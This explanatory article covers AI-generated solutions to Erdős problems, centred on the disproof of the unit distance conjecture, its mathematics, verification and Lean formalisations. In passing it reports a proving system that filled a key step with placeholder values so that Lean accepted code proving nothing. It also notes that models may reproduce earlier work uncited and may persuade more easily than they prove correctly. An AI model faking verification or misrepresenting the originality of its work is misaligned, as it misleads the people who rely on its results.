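Feng and colleagues treat an independent rediscovery as better evidence of Aletheia's ability than a successful search, but the two are hard to tell apart. They checked the system's reasoning logs to see whether it had opened the older source. The logs cannot show what the underlying model learned in training, and they call the resulting risk "subconscious plagiarism". They consider Problem 1089 a very likely case of this. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper with the solution, but it repeatedly mentioned the sequel, which has almost the same authors and title. The evidence for independence is much stronger for Problem 935, since van Doorn posted his comment after the model's training data ended and the logs show no visit to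 that page.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include papers that Aletheia only located, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were unsolved. The survey also gives broader figures for AI solutions to Erdős problems in which human involvement was minor. Depending on how one counts, nobody had found comparable literature for 57 or 61 of these solutions, while for another 24 or 25 it was found afterwards. So roughly three in ten of the solutions that had looked new turned out to have a close precedent. The true share is probably higher, because some precedents will not have been found yet. However, "comparable" is a looser standard than "identical", and Problem 728 shows how different comparable proofs can be.

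The solution to Problem 1196 has a stronger claim to being new. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Price got the solution in the spring of 2026 from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, after leading mathematicians had tried and failed. Tao thought the proof revealed a tighter link between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes than anyone had made explicit, though he could see hints of it in earlier work. By this account, both the result and the argument were new.

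### Whether someone had already disproved the unit distance conjecture

OpenAI published the AI proof together with a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026). After the October claim and so many rediscoveries over the winter, an obvious worry was that this disproof too already existed somewhere. Somebody might have knowingly answered Erdős's question in a paper that everyone else forgot, or might have published a theorem without realising that it implied the answer, as happened with Problem 1089.

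The problem is so well known that a forgotten answer is very unlikely. Alon thinks it is fair to say that every combinatorial geometer had thought about it, as had many mathematicians in other areas.

Most specialists believed the conjecture, so a disproof would also have caused a stir. For the same reason, few people were looking for one. Bloom thinks most of the effort went into proving the conjecture, and Timothy Gowers, who had worked on it a little, writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The lack of a known disproof is weaker evidence against an accidental solution, because people who are sure of an answer have little reason to search other fields for a theorem that contradicts it.

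An accidental solution is harder to rule out. The disproof uses algebraic number theory, and two of the number theorists who commented on it, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had not come across the problem before. Another number theorist could in principle have published the decisive fact without knowing that it applied to this problem. But the companion paper surveys the most closely related arguments, in areas such as error-correcting codes and dense sphere packing, and none of them contains the disproof. Jacob Tsimerman had also looked for a counterexample using number theory, at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, and had made no progress.

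Bloom provided some further evidence on 16 April 2026, when he included Problem 90 in a post on his site called "Top 10 Erdős Problems". He was responding to people who had concluded from the winter's AI solutions that all Erdős problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. He therefore chose problems that had resisted serious work for decades, and this was the only one from discrete geometry. The post shows that before Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, had any reason to defend an AI solution to the problem, he already believed it had stayed open despite serious attempts to solve it. However, the post was not a literature search, and it was online for less than five weeks before the May announcement.

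Together these points make an earlier disproof very improbable. The argument was also new. Erdős's original construction can be read as using a single number field, a system of numbers formed by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. The AI proof uses an infinite sequence of increasingly complicated fields, which Alon and colleagues identify as a new ingredient. Other mathematicians had used such sequences before, but mostly for problems in high-dimensional space, where the idea is more natural than in the plane. Bloom calls the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's.

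### Debts to earlier work

Most of the other ingredients were old. The companion paper's abstract traces the crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to three groups of mathematicians. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a counting argument to produce special elements of a number field. Golod and Shafarevich had shown that suitable infinite sequences of fields exist, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to control the behaviour of prime numbers throughout such a sequence.

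The AI proof adapted these earlier arguments. For example, Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one special element, while the disproof needs a great many. To control primes, the AI proof used a weaker version of what Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published, and the nine mathematicians simplified the proof by using the stronger version.

Wood objects that the AI proof does not properly cite this closely related work. If a human had left out such references, she writes, colleagues would assume he had not known the earlier papers and had found the ideas independently. Nobody can assume this of a model that is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all of the literature. She asks mathematicians to agree on how to cite when AI has suggested the ideas in a paper.

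Her objection is a good criticism of the paper, though it does not affect the novelty of the result. It raises the same difficulty as Problem 1089, where Feng and colleagues could not tell whether the model's argument was new or partly reproduced from earlier work. OpenAI cannot blame the omission on the model alone. According to the companion paper, people used Codex, the company's coding agent, to improve the exposition after the model had generated the proof, and they could have added references then. The companion paper partly makes up for the omission by discussing the earlier work in detail, but someone who reads only the AI proof will miss that discussion.

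Victor Wang raises a different issue, what he calls the "implicit social contract" between mathematicians and AI companies. He asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, when they wrote their papers, expected an AI to use them for headline results that might be worth a great deal of money. He also asks whether mathematicians who put their work online for free mean to give it to AI companies too. Wang thinks the model's chain of thought, the record of its intermediate reasoning, probably shows that it drew on Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work. If so, the influence is easier to trace than in Problem 1089, and Wood's case for a citation is stronger. A citation would still not settle whether the companies should have had the papers, a question that no other contributor to the companion paper discusses.

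## What the unit distance disproof establishes

The AI proof applies these older ingredients to u(n), the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of length one, so u(3) = 3. A fourth point can form a second such triangle that shares a side with the first, and u(4) = 5.

A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 unit distances. A square grid of n points with the same spacing has about 2n when n is large, because nearly every point has one neighbour to its right and another above it.

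In 1946 Erdős found more unit distances in a square grid by using a distance other than its spacing. A circle of radius √65 around a grid point passes through 16 other grid points, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight points, counting both orders and all sign choices. A circle of radius √1105 passes through 32, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways (4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24²). Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 makes these distances equal to 1. For a million points in a 1000 × 1000 grid, that gives about 15.3 million unit distances, compared with 7.9 million for √65 and 2 million for the original spacing.

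The numbers 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 are products of primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of grid points on the circle but also enlarges the circle. Because the circle has to fit inside the grid, a grid of n points allows roughly log n/log log n different primes. Doubling that many times gives n^(1+c/log log n) unit distances, where c is a constant that can be close to log 2, about 0.69. The term c/log log n shrinks to zero very slowly as n grows.

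In 1946 Erdős conjectured that nobody could do essentially better, meaning that u(n) is at most n^(1+C/log log n) for some constant C. He sometimes conjectured only the weaker bound n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

He could prove only a much weaker bound, that u(n) is at most a constant times n^(3/2). Two circles of radius 1 cross in at most two places, so no two points can both be one unit from the same three others, which limits the number of pairs one unit apart. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984. Since then mathematicians have improved only the constant, as Morrison notes in *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound*. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, Tao (2026) gives one reason this bound is so hard to improve. The exponent 4/3 is exactly right when a parabola replaces the unit circle, so proving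 a better bound would require some property of circles that parabolas lack.

The AI proof gives a fixed number δ > 0 and, for infinitely many n, an arrangement of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Since δ does not shrink as n grows, both versions of the conjecture are false.

### Why larger number fields help

Treating points of the plane as complex numbers makes the new construction easier to follow. Grid points are then Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are integers, and the distance between two points is the absolute value of their difference. A grid point a + bi lies on the circle of radius √65 around zero exactly when multiplying it by its conjugate, a − bi, gives 65.

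Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and neither is 13, which equals (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Number theorists say that these primes split. Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a point on the circle, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and multiplying each by 1, i, −1 and −i gives all 16 points.

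Every prime p that splits gives a choice between two factors, which doubles the number of points on the circle but requires a grid with about p times as many points. Erdős had to use a new, larger prime for each doubling, so each doubling multiplied the size of the grid by more than the last.

Larger number fields offer a way around this. The degree of a number field is the number of fractions needed to describe an element. It is 2 for the numbers a + bi, and 4 if √5 is included, since a typical element is then a + bi + c√5 + di√5. Every number field has its own version of the whole numbers, called its integers. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of conjugate integ
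factors, so it provides f doublings instead of one.

Tao estimates that, ignoring all complications, primes of size about p give n^(1+log 2/log p) unit distances. In Erdős's construction p has to grow with n, so the exponent approaches 1. The AI proof keeps the primes fixed and lets the degree grow instead. For p = 101 the estimated exponent is about 1.15, though the complications remove most of the gain over 1.

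The most natural experiment is discouraging, though the idea may look obvious in hindsight. Alon and colleagues include an explanation by Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton. Fixing any field of this type, even one of very high degree, and then using more and more primes as Erdős did only gives Erdős's bound again. That calculation gives no reason to think that the choice of field matters, or that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman searched unsuccessfully for a counterexample using varying fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

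### How the argument works

Like the AI proof, the nine mathematicians' version has to deal with the fact that factorisation in larger fields is often not unique. If one adds √−5 to the fractions, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A prime may then split into factors that are not numbers in the field.

Number theorists restore unique factorisation by working with ideals. An ideal is a set of the field's integers that contains the sum of any two members and the product of any member with any integer of the field. The multiples of a single number form an ideal, but not every ideal has this form. Two ideals are in the same ideal class if multiplying one by some number in the field gives the other. The number of classes, called the class number, is always finite.

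Suppose that a prime splits into f pairs of conjugate ideals, P and P̄. For each pair, one can form k + 1 products of k factors, using P from 0 to k times and P̄ for the rest. Multiplying one product from each pair gives (k + 1)^f possible ideals. There are h ideal classes, where h is the class number, so by the pigeonhole principle at least (k + 1)^f/h of these ideals share a class.

If two ideals are in the same class, one is the other multiplied by a number α. Dividing α by its conjugate gives a number of absolute value 1. For the Gaussian integer 2 + i, for example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) is (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². Comparing every ideal in the class with one fixed ideal produces many such numbers, and adding any of them to a point moves it exactly one unit.

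The collection is large only if h is small compared with (k + 1)^f. The discriminant is a whole number that measures how thinly the field's integers are spread out. A large discriminant allows more ideal classes and leaves fewer points to work with. Discriminants grow with the degree, and in a badly chosen sequence of fields they grow fast enough to cancel the gain.

An infinite class field tower limits that growth. It is an infinite sequence of fields, each containing the one before, in which only primes from a fixed list can ramify. A prime ramifies if its factorization repeats a factor, as with 2 in the Gaussian integers, where 2 = −i(1 + i)². Only ramified primes can divide the discriminant. Because their list is fixed, the discriminant of a field of degree 2f in the tower is at most r^(2f) for some fixed r. The same bound holds for the class number, so the construction yields at least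 ((k + 1)/r²)^f numbers of absolute value 1. Increasing k makes this lower bound as large as necessary.

The remaining step is to turn the field into points in the plane. A field of degree 2f has f essentially different ways of reading its elements as complex numbers. For instance, one can read √5 as 2.236… or as −2.236…, and the arithmetic works either way. Listing all f readings of an element gives it f complex coordinates and so makes it a point in a space of 2f dimensions. The field's integers form a regular grid there, called a lattice. The numbers of absolute value 1 are usually fractions, but they share a common denominator, so a finer lattice contains them all.

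The nine mathematicians shift this lattice suitably and take the points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R. They then project these points onto the plane by keeping only one coordinate of each, and no two points coincide. They work in CM fields, where a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a point therefore moves every coordinate by exactly one unit. If the original coordinates all have absolute value at most R − 1, the new point is also in the set, and the projections of the two points are one unit apart.

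The hidden coordinates must be limited because otherwise infinitely many lattice points would land in every small patch of the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the resulting set of points as a flattened "shadow" of a higher-dimensional grid. Sawhney told the magazine that the set is too difficult to draw, even with few points.

Once k is large enough, the number of partners per point exceeds A^f for some fixed A > 1. The total number of points, n, is at most B^f for some fixed B > A. The number of partners per point is therefore at least n^δ, where δ > 0 stays the same as one moves up the tower and both numbers grow.

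### From 10^(−38) to 0.036

Alon and colleagues work out one case in full. They allow the odd primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to ramify, and 2 also ramifies once i is added to the field. They require 101 to split completely. To show that the tower never ends, they study its group of symmetries. The group has five generators, which are basic symmetries that produce all the others, and at most six relations, which are independent equations the generators must satisfy. One of the six comes from making 101 split. By the theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, a group of this kind is infinite if the number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators. Here that limit is 25/4, or 6.25, so the group is infinite.

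The resulting exponent is about 1 + 6.24 × 10^(−38). This disproves the conjecture, as any fixed exponent above 1 would, but it is a poor measure of the method's strength. In this example r is 510,510, the product of the seven ramified primes, and k is about 7.6 × 10^17. The nine mathematicians chose the smallest k for which the argument works, so the entire gain over 1 comes from rounding up to a whole number. Doubling k in their formula would raise the gain to about 2.5 × 10^(−20).

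The AI proof gives no explicit value of δ. It uses many split primes and sets k = 1, so it has to make all of these primes split without letting the discriminant grow too much. This works because the number of primes that can be forced to split grows with the square of the number of ramified primes. The nine mathematicians call the approach "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. After reading the AI proof, Sawin suggested using a single prime with a large k.

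In *An Explicit Lower Bound for the Unit Distance Problem*, Sawin (2026) tightened every step and obtained a far better exponent, 1.014114. His most important change was probably to allow primes that do not split completely over the whole tower. Primes that split completely are usually large, which makes each doubling less efficient. Sawin could use 22 primes up to 179, including 2, 3 and 5, while letting the 13 odd primes from 3 to 43 ramify. He also used a sharper bound on the relevant class number. His paper is about as long as OpenAI's original, and he says he did not optimise his choices very carefully.

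The page *Erdős unit distance exponent*, part of a collection of mathematical constants that Tao and others maintain, records later improvements to the exponent. On 21 May, the day after OpenAI's announcement, a user of Bloom's site reached 1.03184 by keeping Sawin's argument and having ChatGPT 5.5 Pro search for better sets of primes. By about 25 May a contributor named Naslund, also working with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had improved several steps of the argument and reached 1.03583. In July, Tao gave that figure as the best known.

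Even the record exponent gives a better guarantee than Erdős's rescaled grid from 1946 only for sets of points too large for any computer to store. By the rough formula above, the grid's gain is 0.69/log log n, which is still about 0.13 when n is 10^100. It falls below the record's 0.0358 only when n has around a hundred million digits.

The true growth rate of u(n) remains unknown. Its exponent lies between 1.03583 and 4/3, and there is no strong reason to expect it at either end. Sawin showed that his counting method cannot give an exponent above about 1.243, whichever fields and primes one chooses. If the true exponent is close to 4/3, proving it will take a different construction or at least a better count.

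### What mathematicians built on the disproof

In the companion paper, Bloom gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the disproof had taught mathematicians something new about discrete geometry. He noted that the disproof introduced no powerful geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. But he expected number theorists to start looking at other problems in the field, and they did so within days.

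Tao's July account makes the construction look less isolated. He places it on a scale with Erdős's grid at one end, and in the middle he puts a construction that somebody found with Anthropic's Mythos model after the May announcement:

| Construction | Number of primes | Degree of the field | Unit distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős | grows | fixed | n^(1+c/log log n) |
| Mythos | grows | grows | n^(1+c/log log log n) |
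| AI proof | fixed | grows | n^(1+c) |

The Mythos construction uses fields made by adding many square roots to the rational numbers, so it needs much less number theory. It beats Erdős's grid by enough to refute his 1946 conjecture, but its gain shrinks to zero, so it would not have refuted the weaker form. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* gives another construction that refutes the conjecture but not the weaker form, with an even smaller gain. Tao can easily imagine a history in which someone found the Mythos construction first and later strengthened it into the AI proof.

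A different AI system later reached the main idea too. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure after 15 rounds of exploration. The people who set up that run already knew the conjecture was false, which nobody knew when OpenAI's model worked on it.

The most striking result to follow from the disproof concerns the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős published in 1976. The conjecture states that no large set of numbers has both few different sums of two members and few different products. More precisely, a set of N numbers must have at least N^(2−o(1)) different sums or at least that many different products. The numbers from 1 to 100 have nearly 3,000 different products but only 199 different sums, while the first hundred powers of 2 have 5,050 sums but only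 199 products.

Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed sets of N real numbers with at most N^(2−c) distinct sums and at most N^(2−c) distinct products, for a fixed c > 0, in *The Sum-Product Conjecture Is False for Real Numbers*. They again used number fields of growing degree and bounded root discriminant, which for a field of degree n is the nth root of the discriminant's absolute value. They multiplied a block of the field's integers, which has few sums, by a set of its units, which has few products. A unit is an integer of the field whose reciprocal is also an integer of the field. For example, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. The numbers in an ordinary geometric progression are too far apart for this construction to work, but units are much more plentiful in fields of high degree.

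The saving is tiny; Bloom and his co-authors roughly estimate that c is at least 0.00000087. The conjecture also remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most, because the degree of the fields has to grow with the size of the set. They say the unit distance disproof prompted them to try. They tested ideas on GPT-5.5 Pro, but apart from one short lemma it suggested, the main ideas were their own.

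In *The Minkowski Grid Has Robustly Many Repeated Distances*, Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026) found, for every large n, a single set of n points in the plane with three properties. Some distance occurs at least n^(1+δ) times, any n^(1−δ) of the points include an isosceles triangle, and any n^(1/2−δ) of them include two equal distances. The triangle result confirms a 1980 conjecture of Erdős. Their argument also disproves the unit distance conjecture in a new way, without using ideal classes. Lee had earlier found the result about two equal distances separately, using ChatGPT.

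*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (July 2026) uses the same kind of fields to lower an exponent from 4/5 to 2/3, which is the best possible. The decisive idea for this improvement came from GPT-5.6 Pro.

The method does not transfer to every related question. Erdős also asked for the smallest number of different distances that n points can have, and Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved that it is at least a constant times n/log n. Sawin tried to adapt the new construction to get close to that bound. A well-chosen prime can repeatedly double the number of unit distances, but a prime p lowers the number of different distances by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p each time. This reduction is too small to offset the larger discriminant. Sawin met a similar obstacle with unit distances in three dimensions.

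## How the proof was checked and by whom

Another AI system was the first to check the AI proof. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which contains the proof, describes the process in a statement on the use of AI. OpenAI gave its internal model an AI-written description of the problem and sent the answer to an "AI grading pipeline", which indicated high confidence that the answer was correct. Researchers and mathematicians at the company began to examine it carefully only after that. After some checking and rewriting with the help of AI, they sent a draft to outside mathematicians, including several number theorists, who confirmed that the proof was correct.

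OpenAI does not explain how the grader works or how often it is wrong when it reports high confidence. The error rate matters because, according to its announcement, OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and a grader that reads many wrong answers will probably pass some of them. In Google DeepMind's study the previous winter, human reviewers rejected most of the answers that an AI check had passed. OpenAI's grader may be much better than that, but without an error rate, its verdict was little more than a good reason for a mathematician to read the proof.

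The paper does not name the staff who first read the proof. Computational Complexity's *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a blog post published four days after the announcement, reports that Lijie Chen used the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the answer. Sellke and Sawhney had also run the literature search behind the October posts. Both were working for OpenAI, so their verdict could not settle the matter for anyone outside the company.

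The outside mathematicians saw the rewritten draft, but the paper also prints the model's original answer word for word, so anyone can check whether OpenAI's staff repaired a faulty argument in the rewrite. The original fills about three pages and follows the same steps as the edited version, with small differences. For example, the original requires d²/100 primes to split, where d is the number of generators of the tower's symmetry group. The edited version requires (ℓ − 1)²/100, where ℓ − 1 is a lower bound for d, and either choice works. Bloom also calls the original proof "completely valid".

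Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its train of thought. The magazine probably meant the full reasoning, which ran to hundreds of pages, since the final answer is in OpenAI's paper. The reasoning could help show how the model found the proof, but it is not needed to check the proof.

### From about 7 May to 20 May

Scientific American reported the day after the announcement that OpenAI had given the model the problem two weeks earlier, so around 7 May. In the companion paper, Alon and colleagues cite Bloom's page on Problem 90 with an access date of 9 May. If somebody consulted the page for this paper, work on the paper began at least 11 days before publication. The evidence is thin, because they could have copied the reference, including the date, from an older bibliography.

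The two dates leave about two days for the model's run, the grading, the staff's check and the first contact with outsiders. That is quick but possible, and "two weeks" may be a round figure.

Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, to check the proof because he knew some of the number theory involved, particularly the infinite class field towers on which the argument depends. Litt writes that he soon convinced himself the proof was correct, then spent much of "the following weekend" thinking about variants of it. OpenAI published the result on a Wednesday, so that weekend was 16–17 May at the latest, and he must have finished his check by about 15 May.

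Timothy Gowers heard of the result from Sébastien Bubeck on a Zoom call late one afternoon. He mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture and spent the evening adjusting to the idea that it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". The next morning he and the other authors received an email about the result, and he learned with relief that the model had found a disproof. Gowers does not date the call. Litt also received the email, but it is unclear whether he had checked the proof by then.

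Besides checking the proof, the nine mathematicians wrote a simpler and somewhat more general one, about four pages long, and each added remarks. According to Scientific American, they wrote their remarks without OpenAI's direct involvement. They also discussed the work with at least two others, Peter Sarnak and Kannan Soundararajan, whom they thank. On 20 May OpenAI published its announcement with links to the AI proof, the companion paper and an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. Sawin posted his improved exponent the same day.

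Two weeks is very little time to check a major result, since journals often take many months. Victor Wang thinks it helped that the argument was short. A reader with a semester or two of graduate-level algebraic number theory can follow a complete proof in a few pages, and he writes that this made verification "relatively smooth". He suspects people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if the final version had been even a bit longer.

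Some of those details need no number theory at all. The shorter proof requires 101 to split in the field that one gets by adding √5, √13, √17, √21 and √33 to the fractions. Alon and colleagues state without proof that it does. To confirm this, one only has to find, for each of the numbers 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33, a square that exceeds it by a multiple of 101:

- 45² = 5 + 20 × 101
- 35² = 13 + 12 × 101
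- 44² = 17 + 19 × 101
- 18² = 21 + 3 × 101
- 29² = 33 + 8 × 101

Longer AI proofs already cause the trouble Wang describes. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system has generated, checked and written up. He said that no human has read these papers or is going to read them.

### What each mathematician vouched for

All nine mathematicians signed the companion paper, whose abstract describes the proof in it as "human-verified", so they share responsibility for that proof. Their individual remarks support different claims about OpenAI's result:

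| Contributor | Earlier acquaintance with the problem | What the remarks support |
|---|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Had heard Erdős lecture on it | Importance |
| Thomas Bloom | Had put it in his top ten | Importance and, in one sentence, correctness |
| Timothy Gowers | Had thought about it a little | Importance |
| Daniel Litt | Knew the statement but little of the history | Correctness |
| Will Sawin | Does not mention any | Correctness, indirectly, by building on the proof |
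| Arul Shankar | None | Quality of the argument |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Had briefly looked for a counterexample | Quality of the argument |
| Victor Wang | Had heard lectures on it years before | The checking process |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | None | Quality of the argument, with warnings |

Litt is the only one who describes checking the proof at OpenAI's request, and he leaves its significance to people who know the area better. Gowers discusses its significance but says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. OpenAI said in its announcement that "a group of external mathematicians" checked the proof. This is true of the group as a whole, but not all nine members went through the number theory separately.

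Gowers nevertheless writes that if someone had asked him for a "quick opinion", he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. Editors often ask a senior mathematician for such an opinion on whether a result, if correct, would be important enough for their journal, and leave the line-by-line reading to a referee.

Most of Gowers's remarks are about how hard the proof was to find. He suggests measuring this by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits, an expert without them could try all 2^k possible sets of that length. Gowers therefore adds 2^k to the time the expert needs to finish the proof with the right hints.

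Gowers thinks the hints for the disproof would be fairly short. The first would be to look for a counterexample. Sawin suggested another, to try fields of increasing degree while using prime ideals of bounded size. Gowers admits he is speculating wildly. If he is right, the proof was also easier to check, because a number theorist could rebuild much of it from a few ideas.

Wood warns against concluding too much from one success. The result does not show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong, and she expects that convincing people will often be easier for them than producing a correct argument. That is a reason not to treat praise for the proof's beauty, including her own, as evidence that the proof is correct.

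### How independent the checkers were

A checker is independent if their verdict depends only on the proof. This requires that they can publicly reject the proof without facing consequences. They also need to do some work of their own, because someone who only follows the author's reasoning may repeat the author's mistake.

OpenAI chose these checkers itself and contacted them privately. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that the company gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also approached people who declined or were less impressed. This uncertainty matters more for judging the proof's importance than its correctness, because any number theorist can now look for a gap in the proof, but it is hard to tell whether nine admiring comments are typical of the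 field.

There is no sign that OpenAI paid the nine. In the companion paper they acknowledge funders such as the US National Science Foundation, the Royal Society and the Astera Foundation, which supports Gowers's work on automatic theorem proving. They do not list OpenAI. The omission is only moderate evidence that they were unpaid, because such acknowledgements usually cover research grants, and an author might leave out a small fee.

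Neither OpenAI nor the nine mention a confidentiality agreement. The news apparently stayed private until 20 May, but that doesn't show there was one, because mathematicians often keep quiet about a colleague's unpublished result out of courtesy.

The checkers also had their own reputations to protect. Bloom had publicly corrected OpenAI in October, so endorsing a false proof or another rediscovery would have been especially embarrassing for him. The nine were evidently free to criticise. Wood complains about missing citations, Wang questions the companies' use of mathematicians' work, and Bloom writes that some people in the area may be disappointed by how little the disproof tells them. OpenAI linked to these criticisms from its announcement. But if the nine had found a fatal gap, the company would presumably have announced nothing, and the public might never have heard about the check.

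Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, has since joined OpenAI. Quanta Magazine reports that he announced the move on the day he received the Fields Medal. Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians* (2026) dates the award to 23 July, about two months after the companion paper. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* quotes him as calling AI safety the most important issue of our time, which may be part of why he joined.

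No public source shows when Tsimerman and OpenAI began discussing a job. He may already have been interested in one in May, so a cautious reader can give somewhat less weight to his statement that he would accept the paper for any journal. The result may also have drawn him to OpenAI, since a mathematician who had failed to find a counterexample might well want to work with the people whose model found one. His move is not evidence of an error in the proof, which does not depend on his endorsement.

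The broader difficulty is that many of the people best able to check AI companies' claims could now go to work for them. Alon told Quanta Magazine that several first-rate mathematicians had already left universities for these companies, partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is".

### Why a second proof is better evidence than an endorsement

Readers do not have to trust any of the nine, because the companion paper gives a second proof that they can check for themselves. With only an expert's endorsement, they would know that he was convinced but could not inspect how he checked the proof.

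The second, shorter proof also differs from the AI proof in two parts where a mistake in the AI proof would not carry over. The AI proof uses a tower in which the degree of each field over the base field is a power of 3, while the nine mathematicians use powers of 2. They don't know why the model used 3, though its chain of thought mentions possible "nuisances" with 2. The AI proof also needs many split primes, while the second proof needs only one.

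Sawin's paper is a different kind of check. The AI proof repeatedly chooses "sufficiently large" numbers, and a mistake can go unnoticed in such a step. To get an explicit exponent, Sawin had to calculate what each step gives. Others then improved his exponent, which required understanding the argument well enough to change it.

These derivations are not fully independent of the AI proof, because their authors had read it and kept its basic plan. The companion paper's proof also relies on the same two theorems from the 1960s. One, by Golod and Shafarevich, keeps the tower infinite, and the other, by Shafarevich, bounds from above the number of relations in the tower's symmetry group. If either theorem were false, both proofs would fail, though that is very unlikely after sixty years of use. These theorems were also the main obstacle to checking the disproof by computer.

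### Checking the disproof in Lean

On 28 May, eight days after the announcement, the AI company Logical Intelligence published a Lean version of the disproof, written by its system Aleph Prover. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) gives the length of the Lean version as 33,087 lines. The system began with around 30 assumptions that nobody had proved in Lean and reduced them to the two theorems from the 1960s. The Lean proof therefore shows that the disproof is correct if those two theorems are.

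People still had to compare the two statements with the textbooks. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted Lean, found errors in the first versions, and Aleph Prover then corrected them. Catching the errors mattered because a false assumption can let Lean accept a proof of almost anything. The corrected bound also gives a value for a constant, C₀, that OpenAI left unspecified. OpenAI writes that if the tower's group has d generators, it has at most d + C₀ relations. For the fields in the AI proof, the formula that Logical Intelligence quotes gives C₀ = 2.

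*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a second Lean version from June, with 14,831 lines. It assumes the same two theorems, and its authors checked both statements by hand against the original sources.

A third attempt, by the system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026), failed. Lean's main library of proved mathematics, Mathlib, contains almost none of the number theory that the disproof needs, and the system was not allowed to assume the missing theorems. It represented a number field by a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted the code, but the code proved nothing about actual number fields, and the run later stalled because the geometric steps needed them.

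Morrison has set the full theorem as a challenge in lean-eval, a public collection of Lean problems, where it was still marked "Not yet solved" on 12 June. Morrison's statement does not assume either of the two theorems, so a valid solution has to prove them or find a way around them. A user called plby has since published the repository *Erdos90*, which contains what its description calls a formal Lean proof of OpenAI's counterexample, together with a version submitted to lean-eval. The description does not list the proof's assumptions or report whether lean-eval accepted the submission, so it is uncertain whether the full theorem has been proved in Lean without extra assumptions.

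A complete Lean proof exists for a weaker result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote a one-page disproof of the conjecture exactly as Erdős stated it in 1946, but it does not disprove the conjecture's weaker form. Like the Mythos construction, the disproof uses fields made by adding many square roots, so it does not need infinite towers or either of the two theorems.

*The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* describes how Anthropic's Claude, Harmonic's Aristotle and OpenAI's Codex wrote Alpöge's argument in Lean on 11 June, in one working day. The Lean proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program can check that it proves exactly the intended statement. Alpöge's argument does not verify OpenAI's, but it disproves the 1946 conjecture even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake.

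### Journal publication

As of early December 2026, no journal appears to have accepted either the AI proof or the companion paper. Gowers and Tsimerman wrote only that they would recommend or accept the result, and neither was acting as a referee.

The Combinatorics Foundation will not pay Erdős's $500 prize unless the disproof is published. A referee's report would probably add little to the evidence that the disproof is correct, since others have already rederived the result and written most of it in Lean. But a journal editor would choose the referee, whereas OpenAI chose the reviewers in May.

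## What "solved autonomously" covers

In its May announcement, OpenAI said the unit distance problem was the first problem of such prominence, central to a mathematical field, to be "solved autonomously by AI". "Autonomously" is as vague as "found solutions" was in October. It could mean only that AI found the argument, or that AI did everything from picking the problem to writing the paper.

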